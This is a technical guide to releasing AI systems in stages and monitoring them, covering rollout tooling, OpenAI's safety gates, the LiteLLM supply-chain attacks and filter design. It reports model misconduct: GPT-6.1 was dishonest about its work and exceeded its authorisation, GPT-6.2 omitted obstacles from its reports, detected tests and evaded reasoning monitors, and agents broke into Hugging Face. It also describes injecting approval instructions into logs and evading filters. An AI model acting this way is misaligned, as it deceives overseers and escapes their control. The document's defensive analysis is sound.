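| Tool, owner and version | What it takes in | What it runs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect 0.3.288, UK AI Security Institute | Tasks, rules for scoring them and a model | The model on each task, with tools and an isolated environment if needed | A log of every attempt, with scores |
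| garak 0.17.1, NVIDIA | A model and a choice of attack types | Ready-made prompts that try to cause jailbreaks, leaks and other failures | A report of how often each type of attack succeeded |
| PyRIT 1.1.0, Microsoft | A target system, an attacker's goal and a way to judge success | Attacks over several messages, often with another model writing them | The conversations and a verdict on each attack |
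| promptfoo 0.125.1, OpenAI | A file listing prompts, models and the conditions each answer must meet | Each prompt on each model, plus generated attacks | A table of passes and failures |

A bank could use all four tools for its website assistant. It might run 200 customer questions through promptfoo after every change to the assistant's instructions, and scan the assistant for known weaknesses with garak each night. Before each new stage, its security team could use PyRIT to try to talk the assistant into revealing another customer's balance. If the assistant could also move money, the bank could build a mock payment system in Inspect and count how often the assistant paid the wrong person.

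Test results can stop a release automatically. Many companies use a release pipeline, software that builds and tests each new version in a series of steps. Each step returns zero for success or another number for failure, and a failure stops the pipeline. Promptfoo returns a failure by itself if a test fails or if the pass rate falls below the team's threshold. With Inspect and garak, the team can add a short script that reads the results file and returns a failure if the score is below the pass mark. PyRIT is a programming library, so the team writes the pass rule into its own attack program. Other software can shift traffic to the new version after a pass.

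An automatic gate depends on accurate scoring. A language model often scores the answers, and it may miss a subtle harm or flag a harmless reply, so people should check a sample of its verdicts. The tested model's answers also vary from run to run. Teams should set the number of runs beforehand, because rerunning a failed test until it passes creates the same problem as repeatedly checking a dashboard.

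Even a perfect score doesn't rule out successful attacks. If 500 attack prompts all fail, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of similar prompts could still succeed, and a real attacker will write new ones. Agent Security Index compared the tools' published features but did not test which tool finds the most faults.

All four tools have licences that let anyone read and change the code. This matters most for promptfoo, because OpenAI also sells some of the models that people test with it. The free edition allows 10,000 attack prompts a month, which a team would use up by running 500 on each of 20 releases.

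### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Frontier developers describe their most important gates in safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model becomes dangerous and what the company will do about it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. The details vary between companies.

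OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

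The process begins with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI, uses the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has reached a threshold, the group examines the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

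These gates have clear measures and a decision-maker, but no minimum duration. The standard for safeguards is vague, since they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and the advisory group judges whether they do. Staff are supposed to set a threshold for how well each safeguard works, but the framework contains no thresholds. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

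*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's clauses by how strongly they bind the company. It concludes that the framework requests some safety evaluations but demands none. Its best evidence is that the framework lets the chief executive appoint the advisory group, reject the group's advice and decide without consulting it.

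Part of this criticism would apply to any voluntary policy. For example, Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, which is also true of every other company's framework. The board can also reverse management's decisions, if it is willing to oppose the chief executive. California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe. However, the law does little to limit the chief executive's power to override advice if the company's own rules permit it.

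OpenAI has since added checks earlier in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before external release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. OpenAI hopes to develop this documentation into a full safety case, like those that California requires for driverless cars.

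Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have agreed to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get access to resources such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a bad result, but none of the roles ITPro describes includes the power to stop a release.

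### GPT-6 Astra passes and GPT-6.1 Astra fails

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and now considered them sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests tempted the models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

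These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not give a passing score. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. OpenAI therefore also relies on safety classifiers and account monitoring. A score of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests, and even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

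OpenAI released Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It planned to admit paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short mostly reveals common faults, so the case for releasing a model this capable rested almost entirely on the earlier tests.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of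 new AI model over safety concerns* reports.

The second fault was closely related to GPT-6.1's improved persistence when a task became difficult. Jain said OpenAI had to balance avoiding laziness with staying within what the user had authorised. A gate that measured only completed tasks would have rewarded the model for exceeding that authorisation.

Stopping the release had real drawbacks for OpenAI. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work without help, and the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it had often launched products. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*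 (2026). The decision shows that the company's tests can stop a release, though OpenAI might have decided differently under less pressure.

Jain said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI did not say what the bar was. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds similar to the dishonesty for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted it in return for other improvements. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI had published the standard it used.

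GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make a good alignment test score less reassuring and strengthen the case for comparing test results with behaviour in real use.

Mint reports that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release. A gate before public release could not have stopped those incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a gate before the agents could reach the internet. It has since cut off its frontier training from live internet access.

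## Routing users and limiting access with open-source software

When a version passes a gate, the organisation needs software that gives only the chosen users access to it. Free tools exist for most of this work, but engineers designed many of them for ordinary websites, where a faulty version usually crashes or slows down. A language model can give harmful answers while its servers run normally.

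### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question to the invented assistant. The company's website checks a feature flag to see which version this customer should get. A traffic router passes the question to a server running that version, where the assistant's program adds its instructions and any documents it needs. The program sends everything to the model through a gateway, which checks that the sender may use the model and has not exceeded a quota. In the background, a rollout controller changes the router's settings from stage to stage, and a registry records numbered versions.

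| Layer | Job | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Choose the version for each user | Unleash, OpenFeature |
| Traffic router | Send each request to the old or new version | Istio, Envoy |
| Gateway | Check keys and quotas, then forward the request to a model | LiteLLM, Envoy AI Gateway |
| Model server | Run a model that the organisation hosts itself | KServe |
| Rollout controller | Widen the release, pause it or reverse it | Argo Rollouts, Flagger |
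| Model registry | Store numbered versions of models and prompts | MLflow |

For a gradual rollout, Unleash turns each user's identifier into a number from 1 to 100 and switches the function on for everyone whose number is at or below the chosen percentage. A user's number stays the same, so raising the percentage from 1 to 10 adds people without removing anyone who already has the function. The calculation normally includes the flag's name, which keeps the same people from going first in every release. OpenFeature is a standard way for programs to read flags, so a company that uses it can replace Unleash with another flag system without rewriting much of its code.

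Routers, gateways and KServe can all divide traffic by percentage, but the company should do it in only one place. If the router sends 10% of requests to a new program and the gateway independently sends 10% to a new model, only 1% of requests get both. Another 18% get a mixture of old and new that may be untested.

### A rollout from 1% to 100%

Argo Rollouts works on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs many copies of a program across a group of machines. The team writes the release as a list of steps. Argo Rollouts' *Canary Deployment Strategy* describes the two basic ones, which set the new version's share of traffic and pause the rollout. A third kind of step runs an analysis, in which the controller fetches a measurement and compares it with a limit. With the gate from the previous section, the 1% stage of the invented assistant would look like this:

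| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set the weight to 1 | The router sends 1% of traffic, about 1,000 conversations a day, to the new version |
| Pause for 336 hours | The stage lasts at least 14 days |
| Run an analysis | The controller checks the failure rate and the number of confirmed harms |
| Pause with no time limit | The rollout waits for the head of customer safety |

If the head of customer safety agrees, an engineer runs a "promote" command and the controller moves on to 10%. The company repeats the four steps at 10% and 50%, then sets the weight to 100. Without the last pause, the controller would widen access as soon as the analysis passed. The company should restrict who can run the command, or an engineer could run it without the head of customer safety's approval.

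One analysis after 14 days is too late to catch a serious fault that appears on the first morning. The company therefore needs a second analysis that runs in the background, perhaps every ten minutes, and fails at the first confirmed harm. When an analysis fails, the controller aborts the rollout and the router sends everyone to the old version.

When Argo Rollouts uses a traffic router, by default it keeps every copy of the old version running until the rollout ends, so a company can switch back immediately. By the end, the company has to pay for almost twice as many servers. It can instead shut down old copies as the new version's share of traffic grows, which saves a lot of money if each copy runs a large model on expensive processors. But switching back then takes longer, because the old copies have to start again.

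Argo Rollouts labels an aborted rollout "Degraded". OpenShift's *Getting started with Argo Rollouts* explains that the label means the running version differs from the one the team requested, and does not indicate the application's health. The label disappears once the team requests the old version again.

Flagger automates more of the process by raising the new version's share of traffic by a fixed amount at regular intervals while its checks pass, and rolling back after a set number of failed checks. This works well for faults that appear within minutes. A written list of steps is easier to follow for a two-week stage that ends with a person's decision.

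Argo Rollouts can work without a traffic router, but it then has to approximate each percentage by changing how many copies run the new version. If the company runs ten copies and requests 41%, four will run the new version. With ten copies, the smallest share the new version can get is 10%, and a 1% share would take 100 copies. With a router, the company can run ten old copies and one new one, and send the new one only 1% of the traffic.

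The company can also use the router for a shadow deployment before the first stage. According to Argo Rollouts' *Traffic Management*, the controller can have Istio copy a share of requests to the new version and ignore the responses. Any actions the new version takes while preparing a response still take effect. If the assistant can send emails, the shadow copy might email customers a second time, so the company has to disconnect the copy's tools or replace them with simulated ones.

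### Keeping each user on one version

A router that splits traffic by percentage normally chooses a version separately for each request, and every message in a conversation is a new request. If a conversation has ten messages and the new version gets 1% of requests, the chance that it answers at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

For a customer who has ten such conversations, the chance is 63%. The company would think it had exposed 1% of its customers when it had exposed most of its regular ones.

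Switching accounts partway through a conversation can break it. LiteLLM (2026) reported such a fault in February, when its gateway was spreading requests across several OpenAI accounts. The first request in a conversation worked, but later ones could contain encrypted material from the first. Those requests failed if the gateway sent them to an account in a different organisation, which could not decrypt the material.

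The remedy is to assign versions by user. The company's server looks up the user's flag in Unleash and adds a label to the request, and Argo's controller configures Istio to send every request with that label to the new version. Argo's own traffic weight stays at zero while the company raises the percentage of users in Unleash from 1 to 10 to 50. The server must replace any label sent by the user's browser, or people could add the label themselves and get the new version early.

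Argo Rollouts can still run its analyses and abort the rollout. When it aborts, it removes the special route, so labelled users return to the old version even though the flag is still on for them. The company then has to lower the flag's percentage before trying again, or a rollout that failed at 50% will restart with half of all customers.

Flagger can instead keep people on the new version with a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. This works for visitors who have not logged in, but someone who moves from a laptop to a phone may get a different version.

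Raising the percentage can also move a customer to the new version in the middle of a conversation. To prevent this, the company can store the version number with each conversation and apply the change only to new conversations. If the new version causes serious harm, the company should instead move everyone off it immediately. It is safest to start a new conversation when doing so, because the old version would otherwise receive the harmful answer as part of the conversation and might build on it.

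### Recording what each version contains

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a large language model system to include the model, prompts, safety policies, stored memories, connections to tools and the components that retrieve documents. A change to any of these can change the answers, so the company should give the whole combination one release number. Release 42 might consist of the model's November version, the 18th version of the prompts, the documents as they stood on 1 December, the sixth set of tools and the ninth version of the safety filter.

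Argo Rollouts starts a new rollout only when the team changes the description of the program's copies. If the company keeps the assistant's instructions in a separate database, an edit there reaches every user at once, as CrowdStrike's detection rules did. The company can prevent this by putting the release number in the description and having each copy load only the parts listed under that number.

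MLflow can store these numbered versions and let a team attach a movable name, such as "champion", to one of them. If every copy of the assistant loads the "champion" prompt, moving the name to a new version bypasses the stages, because the assistant changes for everyone the next time the copies load the prompt.

Documents are harder to keep constant. If both versions read the same collection and somebody adds a misleading page, both get worse, and comparing them doesn't reveal the decline. Freezing the collection for two weeks would prevent this, but a bank's assistant would then quote old interest rates. The bank could freeze the explanatory pages and have both versions fetch the rates live.

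A hosted model can also change without any action by the deployer. Developers often offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, but they eventually retire them. The software around a model changes too. LiteLLM traced a July fault partly to a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, use system messages, which carry standing instructions.

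Comparing two releases does not reveal a change that affects both, so the deployer should also ask the assistant the same test questions every day and compare the results with earlier ones. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the deployer cannot roll back to it and needs a second model that has already passed the same gates.

Gateways can also make comparisons misleading. Many can send a request to a backup model when the first model fails to respond, and the company may count the backup's answer as a success for the version that failed. It should record which model produced each answer and count each switch to the backup as a failure for the original version.

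### Feeding a safety score to the controller

Web servers attach a numeric code to every response. The code 200 means success, and codes of 500 and above mean that the server failed. A typical rollout analysis relies on these codes. *Analysis Templates*, from the documentation for Kargo, another open-source release tool, gives an example in which a version passes if at least 95% of requests avoid a server error. If an AI assistant recommends a fatal dose of medicine, the server still returns 200, so the response passes this check. It also passes any check on response times if it arrives quickly enough.

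The July fault in LiteLLM shows that a problem can last for days while requests appear to succeed. It interfered with caching, which saves money by reusing text that the model has already processed. For nearly a week the gateway returned correct answers with HTTP 200 success codes, while daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem.

The measurement periods in standard examples are also too short. One example from Argo Rollouts takes five measurements a minute apart, and in that time the new version of the invented assistant would receive only three or four conversations at the 1% stage.

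The controller can, however, use a score from elsewhere. Argo Rollouts' *Web Metrics* describes how it sends a request to a web address, reads a value from the reply and tests that value against a condition. The company has to build what stands behind the address:

1. It stores each conversation with its release number and a user identifier.
2. A safety classifier marks suspicious conversations, and reviewers decide which ones were harmful.
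3. A small program counts the conversations, failures and confirmed harms for each release.
4. The program publishes the counts at an internal address, and the team writes the limits into the analysis.

After nine days at 1%, the program might report 9,000 conversations, 8,940 of them scored, with 190 failures and no confirmed harm. The background analysis would let the stage continue. A check every ten minutes adds up to about 2,000 checks in 14 days. The program has to correct for these repeated checks before it reports a rise in failures, because the controller only compares the result with a limit.

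The program should report how many conversations it has scored, because a broken classifier also produces a count of zero harms. FutureSearch, a company that sells research agents, missed a similar failure in its billing. *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine update stopped the company from charging customers for six and a half days. It had many alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that fell to zero, and an engineer noticed the fault by accident.

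Zero confirmed harms can also mean that the reviewers have fallen behind. In Argo Rollouts, the team can write separate conditions for success and failure, and a result that meets neither is treated as inconclusive and pauses the rollout. The success condition could require no confirmed harms, no suspected harms awaiting review and at least 13,800 scored conversations.

The counts must cover each release separately. Suppose the old version fails in 2.0% of conversations and the new one in 50%. At the 1% stage, the failure rate for the whole service would rise only to about 2.5%, which an engineer could easily take for ordinary variation.

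Argo Rollouts also lists a plugin that has an AI agent read and compare the server logs of both versions. This might reveal an error that nobody had thought to measure. But server logs often leave out users' conversations, and when the logs do include them, a hostile user could write a message that instructs the agent to approve the release. It is therefore safer to use the plugin for extra warnings than to let it decide whether the release goes ahead.

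### Keys, quotas and shared accounts

A feature flag controls which version people see on a website, but programmers may send requests to a model directly. A gateway can restrict their access by giving each person a separate key. LiteLLM issues such keys and keeps the developer's key on its server. An administrator can limit each key to certain models, cap its requests or spending, and give it an expiry date. Cancelling a key removes one person from the cohort without affecting anyone else's access.

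The administrator should list exact models, because a key that permits every Anthropic model can give its holder each new one as soon as the gateway recognises it, with no checkpoint in between. In February LiteLLM had the opposite fault. For about three hours, its gateway blocked holders of such keys from using a newly added Claude model because an internal list was out of date.

Quotas work better if they count tokens as well as requests, since one request may contain a short question and another a whole book. Envoy AI Gateway can limit both tokens and requests.

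Agents that many people share also need access limits for each user. If a finance agent uses a single key for everyone, a junior employee may be able to use it to do things they could not do directly. LiteLLM (2026) describes a way to pass the requester's identity through the gateway, which then applies that person's model permissions, tool permissions and budget.

None of these controls verifies who is using an account. Suppose each of 1,000 testers shares a login with two friends. The quotas still cap total requests, but the cohort now has 3,000 people. Some of the friends may be people the company meant to exclude, such as children. Each account's history also mixes three people's conversations, which makes gradual harm to any of them harder to detect.

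A reseller can do this on a larger scale by building a website that passes strangers' requests through an approved key, so the developer sees only one busy customer. Limited previews make reselling more tempting because people will pay more for a model they cannot get elsewhere.

Developers can tie logins to a device, use keys that expire within hours and look for accounts that are active in distant places or at all hours. Legitimate customers can also show these patterns of activity, such as a company with offices on two continents. A careful reseller can spread traffic over many accounts so that each looks normal. Requiring a verified identity for every account makes this harder, but some outsiders will probably still get in. Keys and quotas are therefore not enough protection if a single unvetted user could do unacceptable damage.

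Flaws in the gateway can let users bypass the permissions. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that the security company Check Point found two critical flaws in LiteLLM. One could let a user with read-only access reach the administrator's functions and take over the gateway, so a tester in the first cohort could have admitted anyone. The other could expose the keys for the models. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws.

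### The compromises of LiteLLM

Attackers also got malicious code into LiteLLM's own releases twice in 2026. In the first attack, on 24 March, they uploaded two false versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked these versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for passwords and for keys to cloud services and other systems, then sent them to an address that resembled one of the project's own. LiteLLM believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its software.

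The attack affected many companies despite the short window. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked the stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 organisations but stressed that its figure meant exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package, escaped the supply chain attack in March because the image specified the exact version of every component. This did not help on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI and as Docker images. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the images included those with the movable names "latest" and "main-stable". The valid signature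 did not protect users because it only confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of how the attack happened. In May, somebody mistakenly put a master key in a public file. The team marked the exposed keys for cancellation but never cancelled that one. In October, the attacker used it to obtain the access token of the person who owned LiteLLM's code repositories, and then the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM had required releases to be approved from an account locked to a particular device, but earlier that week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

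The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models they gave access to. Anyone with such a key can run models at the victim's expense and bypass the victim's cohorts and quotas.

Companies that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe both times. Installing only releases at least a week old would also have protected users, because the malicious files were available for less than three hours, but this rule delays fixes for flaws like those Check Point found. LiteLLM has announced that it will distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, so that attackers cannot study a fix while users are still installing it. Users outside the private scheme will wait longer for those fixes.

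A company should release a new gateway in stages, as it does a new model, although a small stage protects against only some faults. In September, a LiteLLM version ran out of memory when a model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. A canary release would have missed this fault unless both problems occurred during it. Limiting the new gateway to a small share of traffic does not protect against theft, because a single malicious copy can steal every key it can read. The company can give the new copy separate keys with low spending limits, and keep a way to cancel them directly with the model's developer in case an attacker controls the gateway.

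## Monitoring a stage and withdrawing a system

After admitting a cohort, an organisation has to find out how the new version affects its users, and withdraw it if it harms them. Both tasks depend on preparation, because staff cannot investigate an answer that nobody recorded, and they lose time if they have to work out how to respond during an incident.

### What to record

Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that a transfer abroad is free, and the bank then charges £25. The model may have made up the answer, read an outdated document, or received the wrong fee from a tool. Staff can find the cause only if the assistant's program recorded each step.

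| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Release number, and the model that wrote the reply | Did the fault arrive with the new version? |
| The user's message and the reply, or a summary of them | What went wrong, and how badly? |
| Documents and tool calls, with their results | Where did the error come from, and what did the assistant do? |
| Each filter's decision and score | Did a filter miss a harm or block a harmless request? |
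| Ratings, complaints and other user reports | What did the automatic checks overlook? |

Engineers usually store a record of everything a system did in response to one request as a trace. A trace consists of spans, each covering one piece of work, such as fetching a document or calling a tool. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's trace should include the material it retrieved and the effects of any code it ran, as well as its final answer. Without these, nobody can later reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

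OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard, with accompanying software, for producing traces in a common format. Langfuse, also open source, stores traces and displays a conversation step by step. Reviewers, users or another model can attach scores to each trace. With both tools, the bank could open the customer's conversation and see that the fee came from a page last updated in March, but neither tool can detect by itself that the answer was wrong.

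Traces show some kinds of problem better than others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to distinguish six subjects of monitoring: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how it interacts with people, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Workshop participants discussed interaction with people more than the papers did, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. Problems with it are also hard to see in a trace, because no error message appears when a user leaves a conversation with a false belief.

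Detailed records create a privacy risk because customers may tell a bank's assistant about debts or illness. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Some tools group conversations and show staff only summaries, but a summary may omit the one harmful sentence. The bank could keep summaries of all conversations and the full text of suspicious ones, and delete the remaining full text after 30 days. But if a slow-building harm came to light in the third month, the bank could no longer read most of the early conversations in full.

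No single organisation can monitor every part of a deployed AI system. A deployer cannot inspect a hosted model's internals, and the developer often doesn't know what a customer's product does with the model's answers. Privacy promises to business customers may also prevent the developer from sharing its logs, and companies may not know which AI services their employees use on personal accounts. The bank and its developer should therefore agree before the first stage which records they will exchange after an incident, and how quickly.

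### How a signal becomes a decision

With 100,000 conversations a day at full release, reviewers depend on automatic scoring to pick out the suspicious ones. The scoring often uses a safety classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful.

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose the invented assistant harms someone in one of every 2,000 conversations, or 50 a day at full release, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag 45 of the 50 harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be real.

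In general, if a share p of conversations is harmful, and the classifier flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the share of real alarms is:

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

| Harm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Reviewing 1,045 alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 35 hours, enough work for five people. The company could make the classifier stricter about what it flags. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but reduced the catch rate to 60%, reviewers would see about 130 alarms a day, of which 30 would be real. But the classifier would then miss 20 harmful conversations a day instead of five.

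It may be better to have a slower, more capable model check the 1,045 alarms first. If this model keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 140 cases a day, about 40 of them real. One person could review them in five hours. This calculation assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both overlook the same subtle harms, which is likely when they have similar training, the second model removes false alarms but doesn't help with missed harms.

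Reviewers should also read some conversations that the classifier did not flag. A random sample of 200 a day has only about a 1% chance of including one of the five missed harms, so it is a poor way to find rare faults, but it is much better at revealing common faults that the classifier was not designed to detect. If 5% of replies flatter the user, the first day's sample will contain about ten examples.

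Too many false alarms can lead staff to dismiss real ones. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends grading alerts from minor to urgent and recording each false alarm so that engineers can adjust the system. It recommends a low threshold for mild responses, such as blocking a single output, and a high one for shutting down the model. It also warns that patient attackers can spread out their activity so that the events look unrelated. The company therefore needs to track each account over weeks.

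Some decisions cannot wait for a person. Blocking an answer is useless once the user has received instructions for making a pathogen, so O'Brien and colleagues would let a filter act automatically. People still need the power to intervene when a fault does not match any rule. One option is to let several people stop the system independently, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling a cord.

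Someone also has to have the authority to act at night. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a model begins giving irrelevant answers after 1 a.m. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. The team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep.

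Many organisations may lack a plan for responding to what monitoring finds. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly. Participants also complained about a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and a further concern in the literature is that human reviewers cannot keep up as systems grow. During a staged release, a company can avoid this last problem by admitting new users only as fast as its reviewers can handle the extra alarms.

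### Tools for filtering and review

Monitoring finds harmful answers after users have received them, while a filter can block them beforehand. Several freely available tools support filtering and the human review that follows.

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, from Meta | Labels a message or reply as safe or unsafe and names the type of hazard | Deciding what to do with the label |
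| NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA | Runs checks on messages, documents, tool calls and replies, and can block them | Writing the rules and choosing the classifiers |
| Osprey, from ROOST | Applies rules to a stream of events, such as repeated filter hits from one account | Deciding which patterns are suspicious |
| Coop, from ROOST | Puts flagged cases in queues for reviewers | Hiring and training the reviewers |

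ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that builds safety software for online services. Its tools come from social media moderation, where staff mostly judge posts and accounts. Reviewers of an AI agent also need to see its tool calls, so a company would have to connect the review queue to the agent's traces.

The bank could combine these tools. NeMo Guardrails would send each customer's message to Llama Guard and block requests for help with fraud. It would also use a fixed rule to block any reply containing another customer's account number. Osprey could detect an account that triggers the filter five times in an hour and send it to Coop, where a reviewer would decide whether to suspend it.

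Attackers can evade filters of this kind by changing a message's formatting, alphabet, word boundaries or language while preserving its meaning, as Natanzi and Tang explain. They recommend combining several defences, including controls on what the system may do after it has generated a reply. A filter that examines one message at a time will also miss harm that develops over months. Making a filter stricter can interrupt more harmless work, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did with programming.

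A tool's score on its maker's test set is a poor guide to how it will perform on a bank's customers, so the bank should measure both error rates on its own traffic. Suppose reviewers label 500 harmful conversations and 3,000 harmless ones, and the filter flags 450 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. The estimated catch rate is 90% and the estimated false alarm rate is 1%. With this sample, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.4%, which means 700 to 1,400 false alarms a day at full release. The bank should repeat the measurement for each language its customers use and after every change to the filter.

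Naik and colleagues think organisations also need to connect traces to legal and internal rules. They point out that general monitoring software may record a jump in computing use without showing whether it came from an ordinary data request or a jailbreak. Platforms such as Langfuse analyse the content of conversations, but Naik and colleagues think these platforms cannot prove that nobody has tampered with the system.

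Their own system, Traccia, builds on OpenTelemetry. It records the results of safety checks in each trace and links the trace to articles of the EU's AI Act, including those on logging, human oversight and transparency. It also calculates a fingerprint of each record that would no longer match if somebody edited the record, so an auditor could check whether a company had changed its records after an incident. The fingerprint does not show that the record was complete or that the assistant's answer was safe. Traccia's safety checks monitor conversations but do not block them.

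### Choosing how much to withdraw

When reviewers confirm a fault, the company does not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible corrections into restrictions on users, limits on how often they can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They also suggest returning users to an earlier model while the developer repairs the new one. For the bank's assistant, the main choices would be:

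| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block a topic | The assistant stops discussing investments | Users can reach the topic in other words |
| Remove a tool | It explains payments but no longer makes them | Bad advice continues |
| Restrict the cohort | Only bank staff can use it | The fault can still harm the remaining users |
| Return to the old version | Everyone gets last month's release | The old version may have the same fault |
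| Shut down | Customers call a person instead | Everyone loses the service |

A narrow correction is suitable when staff know the cause of a problem and can isolate it. If a faulty payment tool makes the assistant send payments to the wrong account, removing the tool stops the harm and customers can still ask about their balance. If staff don't know why the payments went wrong, they should remove more functions than seems necessary and restore them as they rule out causes.

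The company can combine corrections. For instance, it might limit everyone except emergency services to ten requests an hour. This requires software that can tell the two groups apart. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone partly because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

Exceptions for trusted customers can also fail. In another invented incident, users of a leaked model learn to bypass the filters on a rival company's model. The company considers letting approved customers keep access but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

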